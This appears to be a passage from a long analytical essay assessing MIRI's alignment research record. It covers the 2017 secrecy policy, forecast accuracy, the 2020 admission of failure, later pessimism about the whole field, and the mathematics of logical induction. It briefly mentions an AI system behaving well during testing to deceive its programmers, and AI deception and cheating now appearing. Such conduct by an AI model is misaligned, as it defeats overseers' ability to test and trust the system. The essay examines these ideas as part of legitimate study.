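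Soares also argued that outsiders would gain little from the work at this stage. Michael Faraday filled hundreds of pages with notes on electricity and magnetism, and James Clerk Maxwell later compressed them into a few equations. Soares compared MIRI's current results to Faraday's notes and preferred to wait for the equations. He believed that small, fairly isolated groups often make this kind of advance. He also now counted the time saved on writing as a real advantage of the policy, reversing the 2017 footnote.

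Soares's Faraday example counts against his argument, though. Soares says that Maxwell found his equations by reading Faraday's work. If Faraday had withheld his notes until he could distil them himself, he might never have published them, because he lacked the mathematics.

Soares said openly that he expected secrecy to make it harder for MIRI to recruit and assess researchers, deprive people elsewhere of useful ideas, reduce the feedback MIRI got from them, make it hard for donors to judge whether the work deserved support, and create social and practical burdens. He planned to offset some of the recruitment problem and was not very worried about slowing down outsiders, but he expected MIRI to bear the other drawbacks in full. On balance, he still predicted "a significant net speed-up".

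MIRI seems to have had the predicted trouble with donors within about a year. It tried to raise $1 million in December 2019 and raised $601,120. Several donors told MIRI that they disagreed with the policy or lacked the information to compare MIRI with other charities. But *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* (2020), published by MIRI, lists eight possible reasons for the shortfall, including the low price of the cryptocurrency ether, a change in US tax law and the lack of any gift above $100,000. MIRI did not know how much each one mattered.

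MIRI did not run out of money. By December 2020 it had received about $6.4 million, of which $4.38 million, or nearly 70%, came from Open Philanthropy (MIRI 2020). Open Philanthropy's share in 2018 had been about 27%. MIRI could afford to lose some of its smaller donors as long as Open Philanthropy kept funding it.

The loss of feedback is harder to measure, but an online question-and-answer session from November 2019 illustrates the kind of feedback MIRI was giving up. In *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*, Shlegeris answered a question about why academic philosophers were sceptical of MIRI's decision theory. He had read two critiques and found their main arguments unpersuasive, but he guessed that one critic was right to complain that MIRI's paper neglected earlier philosophical work. Another participant suggested that the two sides were answering different questions,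 since philosophers mostly ask what makes an act rational, while MIRI asks what procedure to build into a machine. Someone can think standard causal reasoning is right about which acts are rational and still advise against building a machine that follows it.

People could have this argument because the paper was public. Shlegeris spent roughly half his time on technical work, mostly on nondisclosed research. He described this research as thinking about various kinds of mathematics and "implementing things related to the math", and he could not answer many questions about it.

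### Four years of progress reports

MIRI continued to report on how the research was going. In a footnote at the end of 2017, it told donors to expect that most of what it tried would not work, and not to look for immediate success. This turned out to be one of the better forecasts of the period.

Eleven months later, the tone was much more confident. Soares wrote that "none of us expect this research to die soon". He thought it "very possible" that MIRI could resolve enough confusion in time to pass its understanding on to those who would need it. He also reported that, while working mainly on the new research, he had come across a solution to the original version of the tiling problem, the 2014 agenda's question of how a system can trust its successor. He said a paper would be out soon, "or, at least, eventually".

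The paper was still forthcoming in 2019, when MIRI reviewed its progress in 2018. It described progress on the new directions as "steady and significant" and in line with its high expectations, but significantly slower than it would have liked. It blamed the slow pace partly on the usual difficulties of developing software.

Soares's most detailed report appeared in December 2019 (MIRI 2019). He wrote that progress had been slower than he expected, but that he felt less confused each week. For example, he described noticing that order theory, the mathematics of what comes before or above what, was the right tool for three problems that had looked unrelated. He hoped that enough insights like this would lead to exciting results on the main obstacles to alignment, and he expected them "reasonably soon". But he was disappointed by how much time had gone into straightening out his own thinking.

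A year later Soares and Yudkowsky had stopped treating the programme as their main effort. The 2019 forecast of exciting results was therefore wrong, unless MIRI got such results that year and abandoned the work anyway. The 2018 forecast is vaguer. The programme remained the leaders' main effort for another twenty-five months, and whether that counts as dying "soon" depends on what one expects of basic research. Soares wrote in 2019 that years can pass between sizeable results in this kind of work, and by that standard twenty-five months is short.

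Feeling less confused is also weak evidence of getting closer to a solution, because a researcher will feel it whether they are slowly working out the right concepts or building a tidy framework that leads nowhere. Soares did not say how often he had felt the same way about earlier ideas that later failed, which would have helped readers judge how much weight to give the feeling.

MIRI's forecasts about staff and money are much easier to score. The figures come from the appeals and reviews already mentioned and from the 2018 fundraiser, in which MIRI (2018) updated its hiring and spending forecasts.

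| What MIRI forecast | When | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| New research staff in 2018 and 2019 | December 2017 | About 10 | 8, with a ninth due in February 2020 |
| The same | November 2018 | 10 is "doable (though ambitious)" | 8 |
| The same | 2019 | Most likely 6 to 8 | 8 |
| Spending in 2018 | December 2017 | $2.8 million | Just over $3.75 million |
| Spending in 2019 | December 2017 | $3.5 million | About $6 million |
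| The same | November 2018 | $4.4 to $5.5 million | About $6 million |
| Spending in 2020 | December 2019 | $6.4 to $7.4 million | Slightly above $7.4 million |

MIRI's hiring forecasts were good, and the revised one was right. MIRI's *December 2019 Newsletter* (2019) mentions only five new researchers, but three others had joined in 2018, so the two counts agree. MIRI spent more than it had forecast in every year, though partly for reasons that had little to do with its judgment, such as generous donations in 2017 and the cost of moving staff during the pandemic. In December 2019 it forecast about ten more researchers by the end of 2021, but this was no longer well founded a year later, when some of the existing staff were leaving.

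MIRI could estimate how many people it would hire to within two or three, but was much too hopeful about what they would discover. This is not surprising, since an organisation can keep track of its job candidates but has no such way to track future discoveries. A forecaster should be careful not to treat MIRI's accuracy about hiring as evidence that its research predictions are reliable.

If MIRI's counts account for departures, its research team grew from about eleven people at the end of 2017 to about twenty in early 2020. That comes to around 50 researcher-years from 2018 to 2020 for all of MIRI's research. The 2017 programme was the largest focus, but MIRI did not publish how much of this time went to it.

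MIRI had a better way of scoring research but stopped using it. For 2015 and 2016, it rated its progress in five areas from 1 (limited) to 5 (sizeable) and compared the ratings with earlier predictions. Five of the ten predictions were exactly right, three were too high and two were too low. MIRI marked its own work, but these are respectable results for basic research. Scott Garrabrant, who led the work on agent foundations, made five predictions for 2018. Two were right and three were too high.

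Those scores covered only published work, and more of the research stayed private in 2018 than Garrabrant had expected when he made his predictions. MIRI warned that the scores were a poor guide to its overall progress. It then made no predictions for 2019 because it could not tell what it would disclose. But MIRI could have scored the private research on the same scale of 1 to 5 without revealing technical secrets, and outsiders would then have had firmer evidence than a researcher's sense of steady progress.

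### "Largely failed"

In December 2020 Soares wrote that the private research he had been most excited about had "at this point, largely failed". He meant only that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left in the project to keep their main efforts there. MIRI put it more gently in its newsletter, saying that it had made less concrete progress than expected and was scaling the work back.

Soares did not know why the project had failed, and he offered three possible causes:

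- MIRI may have carried out the research badly.
- The subject may be inherently too difficult.
- The theory behind the project may have been wrong.

Each possible cause would lead a forecaster to expect something different of another team. An outsider can't choose between them without seeing the research. Even Soares, who had seen it, was unsure. He and many others at MIRI still had some hope in the underlying theory. Some researchers stayed to try to rescue the project, and others moved to different experiments or left.

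Soares also gave time as a reason for stopping. He thought that the field had a deadline, the arrival of general AI, and that research moving too slowly to meet it should be dropped for something faster, even if it might have succeeded eventually. His verdict therefore combines P(sufficient theory) with P(in time, given the theory), two of the probabilities multiplied earlier. If he had believed general AI was a hundred years away, he might have carried on after seeing the same results. His statement is strong evidence that MIRI did not have a sufficient theory in 2020, but weaker evidence that the approach could never have produced one.

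The verdict concerned the research programme MIRI began in 2017, though people often mistakenly take it to cover everything MIRI had done. When a forum writer described MIRI as giving up on its approach to agent foundations, a MIRI employee replied that the institute was scaling back the research directions begun in 2017 and was still working on agent foundations. The writer explained that they had used the term more broadly, to mean any attempt at a basic understanding of agency. In its next strategy update, MIRI was careful to apply the verdict to the research push it began in 2017.

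The 2020 statement supports the employee's reading. In it, MIRI wrote that it had been running many other research programmes in parallel, and described two pieces of that year's public mathematics, by Garrabrant and Vanessa Kosoy, as especially interesting. According to MIRI's *2017 in Review* (2018), it had already cut back a separate agenda on machine-learning systems in 2017 because it found that work "less obviously tractable" than the others.

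The two main programmes were also related. In 2018 Soares described the new research as attacking the same sort of problem from new angles, and he told readers that if logical induction did not excite them, the new work probably wouldn't either. The same people chose both programmes, with the same taste in problems. The failure of one should therefore somewhat lower a forecaster's confidence in the other, but MIRI did not announce that agent foundations had failed, and forecasters should not score the 2020 statement as if it had.

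### What people inside remembered

Jessica Taylor was a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017 and contributed to logical induction. Her 2021 account, *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, also covers the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a closely linked training organisation. She wrote that MIRI became very secretive as its leaders came to expect general AI sooner. Many of her colleagues had secret projects that she learned almost nothing about. She said that researchers were told not even to ask one another what they were working on, because someone with a secret project might then have to reveal that it existed. Instead, they were to talk to an executive, who could put people with similar projects in touch.

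If that is accurate, it weakens MIRI's assessments of its own work in 2017. Colleagues who can't ask about a project can't point out its mistakes, so very few people could judge whether it was going well. The November 2018 policy had a different purpose. Soares said it let researchers share ideas inside MIRI first and worry about the dangers only before releasing them more widely. Both accounts may be right, since Taylor had left by then and MIRI may have relaxed its internal rules when it became stricter about sharing work outside.

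Taylor's memoir is mostly about mental health, and so was the argument that followed. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander disputed her account of what had caused several people's breakdowns. Soares replied that he thought Taylor was truthfully reporting what she remembered, but that she had misunderstood some of their conversations. For example, she had written that he said "we" must use AI to create a copy of a human mind. He said this was only his best concrete idea at the time, that he was not very confident in it, and that by "we" he meant humanity. Taylor answered that she had offered it as an example of a plan, and added a link to his correction. None of his examples concerned the rule against asking about projects.

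Taylor was harsher about the research in the comments on her essay *Occupational Infohazards* (2021). She wrote that MIRI had produced many fewer good publications since 2017 and that she did not believe its private research was as good as its earlier public work. Soares said that many of her claims in the essay seemed "rooted in truth, but weirdly distorted", and other commenters complained that she presented her interpretations as facts.

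Her opinion of the private research deserves little weight as testimony because, by her own account, she had seen almost none of it. She inferred its quality from the lack of publications, as any outsider could, and admitted that disillusionment might have led her to exaggerate the change. Her report of the secrecy rule is more valuable because she had been subject to it herself.

In her reply to the first essay, Kosoy, a research associate at MIRI, suggested a compromise in which MIRI would be less secretive about its management and high-level plans but would not necessarily reveal more of its technical work. She feared that a scandal at MIRI might ruin the reputation of the whole field. Her proposal would also have helped forecasters, who could infer more from a team's silence if they knew what it planned to do after a success.

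### What silence tells an outsider

Suppose a small team has worked in private for some years and published no solution. Before considering that silence, a forecaster gives the team a 10% chance of having found a sufficient theory. How much should the silence lower that estimate?

How much a team's silence lowers the odds that it has succeeded depends on how likely it would have been to announce a success. As an illustration, suppose that 100 of 1,000 teams have succeeded and 900 have failed, and that a failed team never announces anything. If a successful team announces its success with probability 0.3, 70 of the successes are silent, along with all 900 failures, so the chance that a silent team has succeeded is 70 out of 970, or about 7%. If that probability is 0.9, only 10 successes are silent, and the chance falls to 10 out of 910, or about 1%.

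In symbols, with p as the starting probability and d as the probability that a success would be public by now:

P(success given silence) = p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

An outsider can therefore learn almost as much from the silence of a team that publishes everything as from an admission of failure, but hardly anything from the silence of a very secretive team. When d is zero, the estimate stays at 10%.

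There were arguments for both a high and a low value of d for MIRI. Soares wrote that the findings would eventually have to go out into the world if they were going to be useful. MIRI also needed recruits and donations, and publishing a solution would have attracted plenty of both. But Soares wanted to keep the option of sharing results only with chosen groups. The developer that MIRI had imagined in December 2017 would have tight security and keep its own research closed, so MIRI might have given it a complete theory without the public hearing of it. Taylor's second essay also supports a low value. It had seemed to her that MIRI's leaders were encouraging her to see many AI organisations as dangerous rivals who could not be reasoned with about alignment, and people who hold that view have less reason to publish.

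Silence lowers the estimate more the longer it lasts. Suppose that 90% of successful teams eventually go public, but only a third of those do so within two years of succeeding. After two years d is 0.3, and the same team's silence would lower the estimate from 10% to about 7%. Much later d approaches 0.9, and the estimate would fall to about 1%. An outsider in 2019 could not have concluded much from two years of silence by an institute that had announced very long delays.

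The result also depends heavily on the assumption that failed teams never announce anything. If half of the 900 failed teams admit failure, only 450 remain silent. With d at 0.3, the chance that a silent team has succeeded is then 70 out of 520, or about 13%, so silence slightly raises the estimated chance of success. Most organisations that depend on donations probably admit failure less readily than this. MIRI did admit it, after more than three years, and from then on its leaders' statement was far better evidence about the 2017 programme than the absence of papers. A team with a solution has little reason to tell its donors that it has failed and to let its researchers leave.

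The lack of a publication is still a poor guide to whether MIRI obtained a smaller result. Soares had a solution to the tiling problem in 2018 but put little time into writing papers, and MIRI may have other theorems that nobody outside has seen. Counting publications from these years will probably understate how many formal results MIRI obtained, though it is much less likely to miss a sufficient theory.

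## Reading the statements of limited progress since 2021

Soares's statement of December 2020 concerned a single research programme. Four years later, MIRI (2024) wrote that alignment research, "both at MIRI and in the larger field", had gone far too slowly to prevent disaster. MIRI's leaders widened their verdict in several steps, and along the way they made four claims that readers easily run together:

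1. *The work failed.* A project did not produce what its researchers hoped for.
2. *The work was too slow.* It may have been getting somewhere, but general AI will probably arrive first.
3. *Nobody is on course.* No team anywhere has an approach that is likely to work in time.
4. *Unaided humans should not attempt it.* People should find ways to become more intelligent first, and then solve alignment.

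If the work failed, a forecaster should lower the estimate for MIRI and for teams like it. If it was only too slow, that mainly lowers P(in time, given the theory). The claim that nobody is on course covers every team, but it depends on MIRI's opinion of other people's work. The claim about unaided humans is advice, and someone could follow it and still give a small team a 5% chance.

### A verdict on the whole field

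In September 2021 Yudkowsky answered questions from mostly anonymous guests in an online chat, which MIRI published that November. One guest asked how he would reassign the field's researchers. He said he didn't know, and that he saw no way out "through hard work alone". He could suggest only preparing for a miracle, meaning some development that showed he was wrong about part of the situation.

He thought the main obstacle was technical. In his view, whoever built general AI first would have between three months and two years before somebody else did too. To prevent a catastrophe in that time, the first group would need a system powerful enough to stop the others, and he expected aligning it to take longer than two years.

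Asked about the safety community as a whole, Yudkowsky said "Very grim". He thought most researchers picked projects they knew would succeed and lead to a publishable paper, which ruled out real research from the start. One exception was Christiano, who had attended MIRI's first workshop and was at least trying to have foundational ideas. Yudkowsky thought those ideas were all wrong, but that ten more people like Christiano might get something right. He also thought Chris Olah, who studies what goes on inside neural networks, was working towards something important but would get there far too late. He credited MIRI's own researchers with some useful notions "here and there", such as Taylor's quantilizers. A quantilizer picks at random from among the better actions instead of always taking the highest-scoring one, which makes it less likely to choose something extreme and harmful.

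This is a harsh opinion of the field, but it doesn't concede that MIRI achieved nothing. It also depends on a deadline. When a guest objected that people solve big problems by solving many small ones, Yudkowsky did not deny that this works over decades. He suspected the guest expected general AI to arrive later, and alignment to be easier, than he did. MIRI opened the transcript with a forecast by Soares, who gave about an 85% chance of general AI by 2070. Soares added that he would not be all that shocked to learn that some group was already on the brink.

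Yudkowsky's evidence was his own reading of other people's research, and others who knew that research disagreed. Steve Omohundro, who took part under his own name, accepted most of the specific points but was much more optimistic, because he saw mathematical proof as a powerful way to constrain intelligent systems. A commenter on the LessWrong copy, *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, complained that readers of the transcript couldn't see how isolated MIRI's view was. The commenter said that every researcher they knew outside a core group at MIRI thought "prosaic alignment", which means aligning systems built with roughly today's methods, was possible, if perhaps very hard. They counted Evan Hubinger, then at MIRI, among those researchers. This does not refute Yudkowsky's main claim, because a problem can be solvable in principle while nobody is on course to solve it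 in time.

### The two essays of 2022

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky published an essay titled "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy". Because of the date, readers wondered whether he meant it. A colleague explained, with Yudkowsky's and Soares's approval, that only the title and one of its answers were jokes, and that expecting doom is not a strategy.

A critic summarised the serious part in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*: humanity is very likely doomed, because alignment is extremely hard and nobody has a plausible strategy or is on track to find one, but people should still try to raise the log odds of survival. On a log-odds scale, going from 1:10,000 to 2:10,000 counts for as much as going from 1:10 to 2:10, so research can be worth doing even if it will almost certainly fail. The critic objected to the slogan, which sounded depressing and likely to reduce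 people's motivation.

Yudkowsky set out his reasons that June in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of forty-three numbered points. He thought alignment was possible, and that people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing all the simple ideas that work. He compared the situation to the history of neural networks. For decades researchers used a complicated function, the sigmoid, to set how strongly each artificial neuron responds. Then they found that a far simpler function, which just replaces negative numbers with zero, worked much better.

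Yudkowsky worried about having to find such ideas without being able to test them properly. He still did not expect tests on weak systems to reveal every problem of strong ones. A strong system, for example, might behave well to deceive its programmers. He thought people would work out which ideas were right within a hundred years if they could try again after every failure, but he expected the first serious failure with a superintelligence to kill everyone.

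Yudkowsky thought that a sufficient theory exists and may be simple, but he was pessimistic about finding it by the deadline and without feedback from dangerous systems. For someone estimating the odds of such a theory, this is a little more encouraging than the title suggests.

He said he would accept a powerful system with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, as long as it could perform a "pivotal act", meaning something drastic enough to stop everyone else from building an unaligned system. A team could learn to make limited systems safe and still not meet that requirement. One forum reader replied that many researchers do not expect a single project to face such a moment. They expect early signs of misalignment, smaller disasters before any big one, and no project with a vast lead, so they see the task as overseeing systems better as those systems improve.

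In the last part of the essay, Yudkowsky wrote that the field was making no real progress and would not recognise it if it happened. He thought another billion dollars would mostly produce noise, and that funders could not tell good work from bad without his help. As evidence, he said that after twenty-one years he was still the one who had to write such a list, and that every plan he had seen had obvious holes.

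If he is right that nearly everyone else who might check his verdict is incompetent to do so, outsiders have no way to check it. He was also certain that some of his own analysis was wrong, though not necessarily in a way that would give more hope. A forecaster should treat the essay as the opinion of one expert who had thought about the problem for longer than almost anyone and had helped choose a research programme that largely failed.

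### Too slow for which deadline?

In January 2024 Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, published a strategy update that made policy and communications the institute's priorities. He wrote that there had not been much progress on alignment relative to what was required, "including at MIRI". He thought most of the field was either working on other things or assuming the hard parts away.

He was comparing progress with what was required, not denying that MIRI had proved good theorems. He said MIRI was changing strategy because it had less hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and because the public had responded better than expected to warnings about AI. He did not expect policy work to succeed either, but he knew of no plan with a better chance. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) again used the phrase "in time".

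The update also reported an autumn 2023 poll of most of MIRI's researchers. The median forecast for general AI was 9 years away, and the mean was 14.6 years. Most answers were under ten years, but one was 52, which pulled up the mean. MIRI did not give the number of respondents, but if there were ten, the mean without that answer would have been about 10.4 years.

A team's odds depend heavily on the deadline. If it has a 1% chance each year of completing a sufficient theory, its chance of finishing is about 9% within 9 years and about 41% within 52 years. The median researcher and the one who answered 52 could therefore agree about the quality of the team's work and still disagree about whether to fund it. People who choose to work at MIRI are probably more inclined than others to expect general AI soon, so a forecaster should be ready to use a different deadline.

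A MIRI employee had drawn the same distinction in 2022 while answering questions online. According to this employee, Yudkowsky and Soares felt that their past research efforts had produced some results but had failed, because the results were arriving too slowly to help save humanity. The employee added that neither man had checked this description.

In June 2024 MIRI applied this reasoning to its oldest research programme, agent foundations, and ended its support. MIRI (2024) announced that the team, including Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month to work independently. Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic about such work producing significant results "within the relevant timeframes". The institute praised the team's "stellar work" and did not call the research a failure. It said it had considered giving the team a new focus, or continuing to handle the team's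 money while it operated as a separate group.

When MIRI (2024) posted this newsletter on LessWrong, a reader asked in the comments why an institute that wanted a long halt to AI development would drop research that could use the extra time. If slowness were the only problem, a halt of several decades might solve it. But a reply from MIRI's side said that the leadership did not have enough "aggregate hope" in agent foundations to keep supporting it, though the reply's writer was glad that the research existed. MIRI's leaders therefore seem to have doubted the approach itself as well as its speed, or at least to have preferred other uses for the money.

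### Dissent from people who knew the work

Abram Demski, one of the researchers who lost their jobs, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that he expected to continue working on agent foundations, as people inside and outside MIRI had advised. His main interest was still the tiling problem, which he described as the question of when one intelligence can trust another.

Demski also suggested that secrecy had slowed the research significantly, because secret research lacks the feedback that public research gets. Soares had expected secrecy to speed the work up. Demski had worked both in secret and in public, although he could not know how fast the same research would have gone in public. If he is right, some of the slowness had nothing to do with the difficulty of alignment, and a similar team that published its work could make faster progress than MIRI did.

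He remembered an idea at MIRI that "something would happen" if the researchers came up with something good enough, but he never learned exactly what. This affects the chance that anyone would use a theory, because a plan for putting it into practice would also have to exist before the deadline.

Another supporter of the team had drafted an open letter against MIRI's decision, arguing that this kind of theory might be critical and should be ready for a time when AI systems could speed up research. After talking to the researchers, the supporter decided the researchers would be better off in an organisation that believed in their work, and did not publish the letter. The supporter and Demski both thought the research should continue, but neither predicted that it would succeed.

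There was also disagreement inside MIRI. In a footnote to the January 2024 update, a researcher supported the policy campaign in the short term but argued that research was MIRI's greater strength over the medium and long term. The researcher wanted MIRI to keep doing substantial research and hire more people to run experiments. This work would support regulation, for example by developing safety standards, and could draw on agent foundations for theoretical frameworks. The researcher also expected that persuading decision-makers at AI companies would achieve more in the next one to three years than seeking new laws. These views support keeping researchers at MIRI, but they aren't evidence that a sufficient theory was any closer than Bourgon believed.

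### Leaving alignment to smarter people

In another footnote to the update, Bourgon reported that Soares and Yudkowsky thought humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its present level of intelligence. They thought people should first find ways to improve human intelligence, perhaps by running copies of human minds on computers, and then have those smarter people work out alignment. Soares had suggested this as an alternative to building general AI from scratch. Others at MIRI had varying degrees of hope in the idea.

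Yudkowsky had made a similar proposal in a 2023 interview. He thought making people smarter had a chance of going well, but making an extremely smart AI had no realistic chance of going well at that point. He doubted there would be time for genetically engineered people to grow up and help.

This appears to conflict with his view in *AGI Ruin* that ordinary human science could solve alignment in a hundred years with unlimited attempts. But he did not expect people to get a hundred years or a second attempt, and smarter researchers might need less time and fewer attempts. No enhanced humans exist, so neither he nor Soares could point to evidence that they would succeed. Some readers of the update also doubted that a copied and greatly enhanced human would be safe, because even a kind person with that much power could destroy everyone else by accident. For a forecaster, the recommendation mainly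 confirms that MIRI's two most senior theorists gave today's researchers very low odds, though they did not give a number.

### What MIRI says now

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. In the book's online supplement, under the question *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead and make sure good guys have the lead?*, they write that AI researchers have "almost no chance of success". They compare these researchers unfavourably with the operators at Chernobyl, who had a reactor that physicists understood and safety manuals they could have followed.

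They use the phrase to describe the engineers now building AI systems at companies, who they say lack a theory of how those systems work. It therefore shouldn't simply be used to estimate the odds for a small group of theorists.

At the end of 2025, MIRI was asking for donations for its communications and governance teams, and was still funding a small amount of alignment research. When a forum user asked which past projects had succeeded, an employee, speaking personally, said that agent foundations had been a "slam dunk" at the time, because the team did a lot of good research and its ideas became basic to discussions of agency. The employee said that a research push of "2020/2021" had been the right bet but had produced "(essentially) nothing". Those dates do not fit the 2017 programme, which MIRI began scaling back in late 2020, so the employee may have meant the end of that programme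 or a different project.

The employee's praise for agent foundations is compatible with Bourgon's statement that MIRI had made little progress. The employee was judging whether the team had produced formal results and useful concepts, while Bourgon was judging how close anyone had come to a solution. The employee also said that MIRI's staff seemed "pretty calibrated" when they gave a percentage chance that a project would work. The employee gave no figures, and MIRI has published very few such percentages for its research, so outsiders cannot check this claim.

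In the same discussion, a critic quoted Clara Collier's review of the book in *Asterisk*, which said that Yudkowsky had once expected people to write advanced AI by hand and had reached the same conclusions about neural networks that learn from human text. The employee answered that the danger had never depended on how people build the system, that learned systems were even harder to understand, and that some of the deception and cheating MIRI had long predicted was now appearing. If the employee is right that the method doesn't matter, the book's verdict is largely Yudkowsky's earlier judgement, and a forecaster should not count it as a separate one.

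### Whether MIRI has a motive to stress failure

MIRI now benefits when people believe that nobody is close to solving alignment. In December 2024 it summarized its public message as, roughly, that nobody is anywhere near ready to build a superintelligence, so nobody should build one. If a small team were about to finish a sufficient theory, the case for a long halt would be much weaker. That is a reason to treat MIRI's statements about the field since 2023 with more caution.

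But MIRI made its main admission in December 2020, more than two years before the campaign. It still presented itself to donors as a research institute then, so admitting that its largest project had failed could only make fundraising harder.

Yudkowsky's pessimism about the field also predates the campaign. In the 2021 chat, a guest asked about creating public fear of AI research. Yudkowsky asked what people would do with a delay of three months or two years, and worried that frightened governments would decide to build the technology first. In *AGI Ruin* he still argued that restraint by the leading developers would only postpone catastrophe. So he already thought that nobody was on course to solve alignment when he still thought a public campaign would probably be useless or harmful. This suggests that MIRI's pessimism led to the campaign, rather than the reverse.

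A financial motive is harder to establish. In December 2024 MIRI had about $16 million in reserve, enough for just over two years, and it called off a planned fundraiser. It did not know whether its new work would be easier or harder to fund than research. A year later it expected to have $10 million left and wanted to raise $6 million, so it had more reason to make its case forcefully. MIRI spent far more on producing and promoting the book than the book earned, so it was not a way to make money.

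Another possible motive, unrelated to the campaign, is the comfort of believing, after your own project fails, that nobody else could have succeeded. In 2020 Soares allowed that MIRI might have carried out its research badly. He and Yudkowsky later wrote much more about the difficulty of the problem and the faults of other researchers. They may have learned more about both, but this motive would have been present in 2021, when the verdict on the whole field first appeared. It gives a forecaster more reason to discount MIRI's opinion of other teams than to discount its admission about its own work.

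## Checking the self-assessments against results and outside reviews

Outsiders can judge the quality of MIRI's published work without relying on MIRI's own assessment. Mathematicians can check its proofs, and in 2016 Open Philanthropy asked a dozen experts for their opinions while deciding how much money to give MIRI. Both kinds of evidence mostly concern agent foundations, because the 2017 programme left outsiders almost nothing to check.

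MIRI calls most of this research "highly reliable agent design", which covers the agenda's work on world-models, decisions, logical uncertainty and smarter successors. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) describes it as one of the most controversial and ambitious approaches to AI safety.

### Logical induction in detail

In logical induction, a reasoner sets prices for shares that pay a dollar if a statement is true. The reasoner meets the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader can exploit those prices. "Exploit" needs an exact definition because a gambler with unlimited credit can make almost any market look beatable.

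Each day a theorem-proving process rules out some combinations of true and false statements. Call any combination it has not yet ruled out a possible world, and let V(n, w) be the trader's total gain or loss by day n if w turns out to be the real world. The trader exploits the prices if two things hold:

- There is a fixed sum b such that V(n, w) is at least −b on every day n and in every world w still possible on that day.
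- V(n, w) has no upper limit.

According to *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a condensed version of the work, an algorithm can meet this criterion for any theorem-proving process.

A trader can profit from bad prices without knowing any mathematics. If a statement costs 40 cents and its negation costs 45, the trader buys both for 85 cents and collects a dollar, since exactly one is true. A reasoner that kept making this mistake would lose money forever, so its prices for a statement and its negation must eventually add up to about a dollar.

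Garrabrant and colleagues used the same kind of argument to prove that the price of every statement converges. Suppose a price keeps swinging from below 40 cents to above 60. A trader can buy low, sell high and make more than 20 cents a share on each swing. But if it bought 10 shares before the first sale, 100 before the second, 1,000 before the third and so on, its possible losses would grow without limit and it would fail the first condition. The trader in the proof avoids this by never holding more than one share.

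The prices can also rise before the proofs are found. If an efficient rule produces an endless list of provable statements that need longer and longer proofs, the reasoner's price for the nth statement on day n gets closer and closer to a dollar, even if the theorem prover won't reach that statement for years. Otherwise, a trader could repeatedly buy underpriced shares, wait for the proofs and collect the dollars.

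Self-reference was a harder obstacle. A statement can be about its own price, such as "today's price of this statement is below 50 cents". It is true at any price below 50 cents, so traders should buy, and false at 50 cents or more, so they should sell. If they can switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, no price balances the market. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore allowed only strategies that change continuously with the price. Traders then buy less and less as the price approaches the switching point, and a balancing price always exists. This lets the reasoner hold accurate beliefs about its own beliefs without paradox.

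The algorithm that produces the prices works in four steps:

1. List every efficient trader, by going through all pairs of a program and a time limit and stopping each program when its time runs out.
2. Make copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and shrink any trade that could lose more than the budget in some possible world.
3. Merge the copies into one trading firm, giving trader number k with budget b a weight of 2^(−k−b). The weighted budgets add up to $2, so the firm can never lose more than that.
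4. Each day, work out how the firm would trade at every possible set of prices, and post prices at which it can gain only a tiny amount. These amounts shrink so quickly that their total stays limited.

If any trader could exploit the prices, the firm that includes it could too. But the firm's total gains are limited, so no trader can.

### Why nobody can use it

These guarantees set no time limit, and Garrabrant and colleagues proved that no computable rule can give the number of days after which the price of a provable statement will stay within, say, one cent of a dollar. Anyone with such a rule could find out whether a given statement has a proof by waiting that number of days and checking the price. If the price was too low, there would be no proof. The price of an unprovable statement never settles at a full dollar, so a strict enough version of this test would always detect it. Logicians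 have known since the 1930s that no program can sort provable statements from unprovable ones in general, so the rule cannot exist.

Another of their theorems illustrates the weakness. A sequence of prices that meets the criterion would still meet it if someone replaced only the first million days of prices with nonsense, so the criterion wouldn't help a developer who wanted to rely on a particular day's price.

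The algorithm is also extremely slow. Its inventors called its running time "abysmal" and did not specify it, because it depends on the order in which the traders are listed. They never intended the algorithm for practical use and compared it with Solomonoff's theory of learning, which no computer can run. Solomonoff's basic idea, to consult many predictors and reward the accurate ones, is nevertheless common in statistics and machine learning. The inventors hoped that logical induction would be useful in a similar way and suggested testing a small market of simple traders in a limited field, but in 2016 nobody knew whether that would work.

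They also listed problems that logical induction leaves open. For example, the algorithm has nothing like a scientist's ability to invent a theory, because it simply tries every possible pattern.

The open problem that matters most for the rest of the agenda is how to reason about what would follow if a provably false statement were true. In 1993, a mathematician could sensibly discuss what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false. After the proof in 1994, ordinary logic allows any conclusion to follow from its falsehood, including 1 = 2. A deterministic program faces this difficulty whenever it compares its options, because it will take only one, and someone who knows its code could prove that it won't take the others. Logical induction gives no guarantee of sensible answers about what would happen if the program took one of those other options, so it did not solve the agenda's central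 problem in decision theory.

### The rest of the published work

One attractive result on decisions predated MIRI's agenda. Bárász and colleagues, several of them from MIRI's early workshops, had studied programs that read each other's code before playing the prisoner's dilemma. One program cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two copies of it find this proof and cooperate. It finds no such proof against a program that always betrays, so it betrays as well and nobody can take advantage of it. Soares and Fallenstein said such results made them optimistic.

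Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares presented in 2017, is more general. An agent following the theory chooses as though it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs, so it cooperates with an exact copy of itself. With an inexact copy, the agent needs to know how much of the copy's behaviour would change along with its own. The theory relies on an account of how to answer such "what if" questions, and nobody had supplied one.

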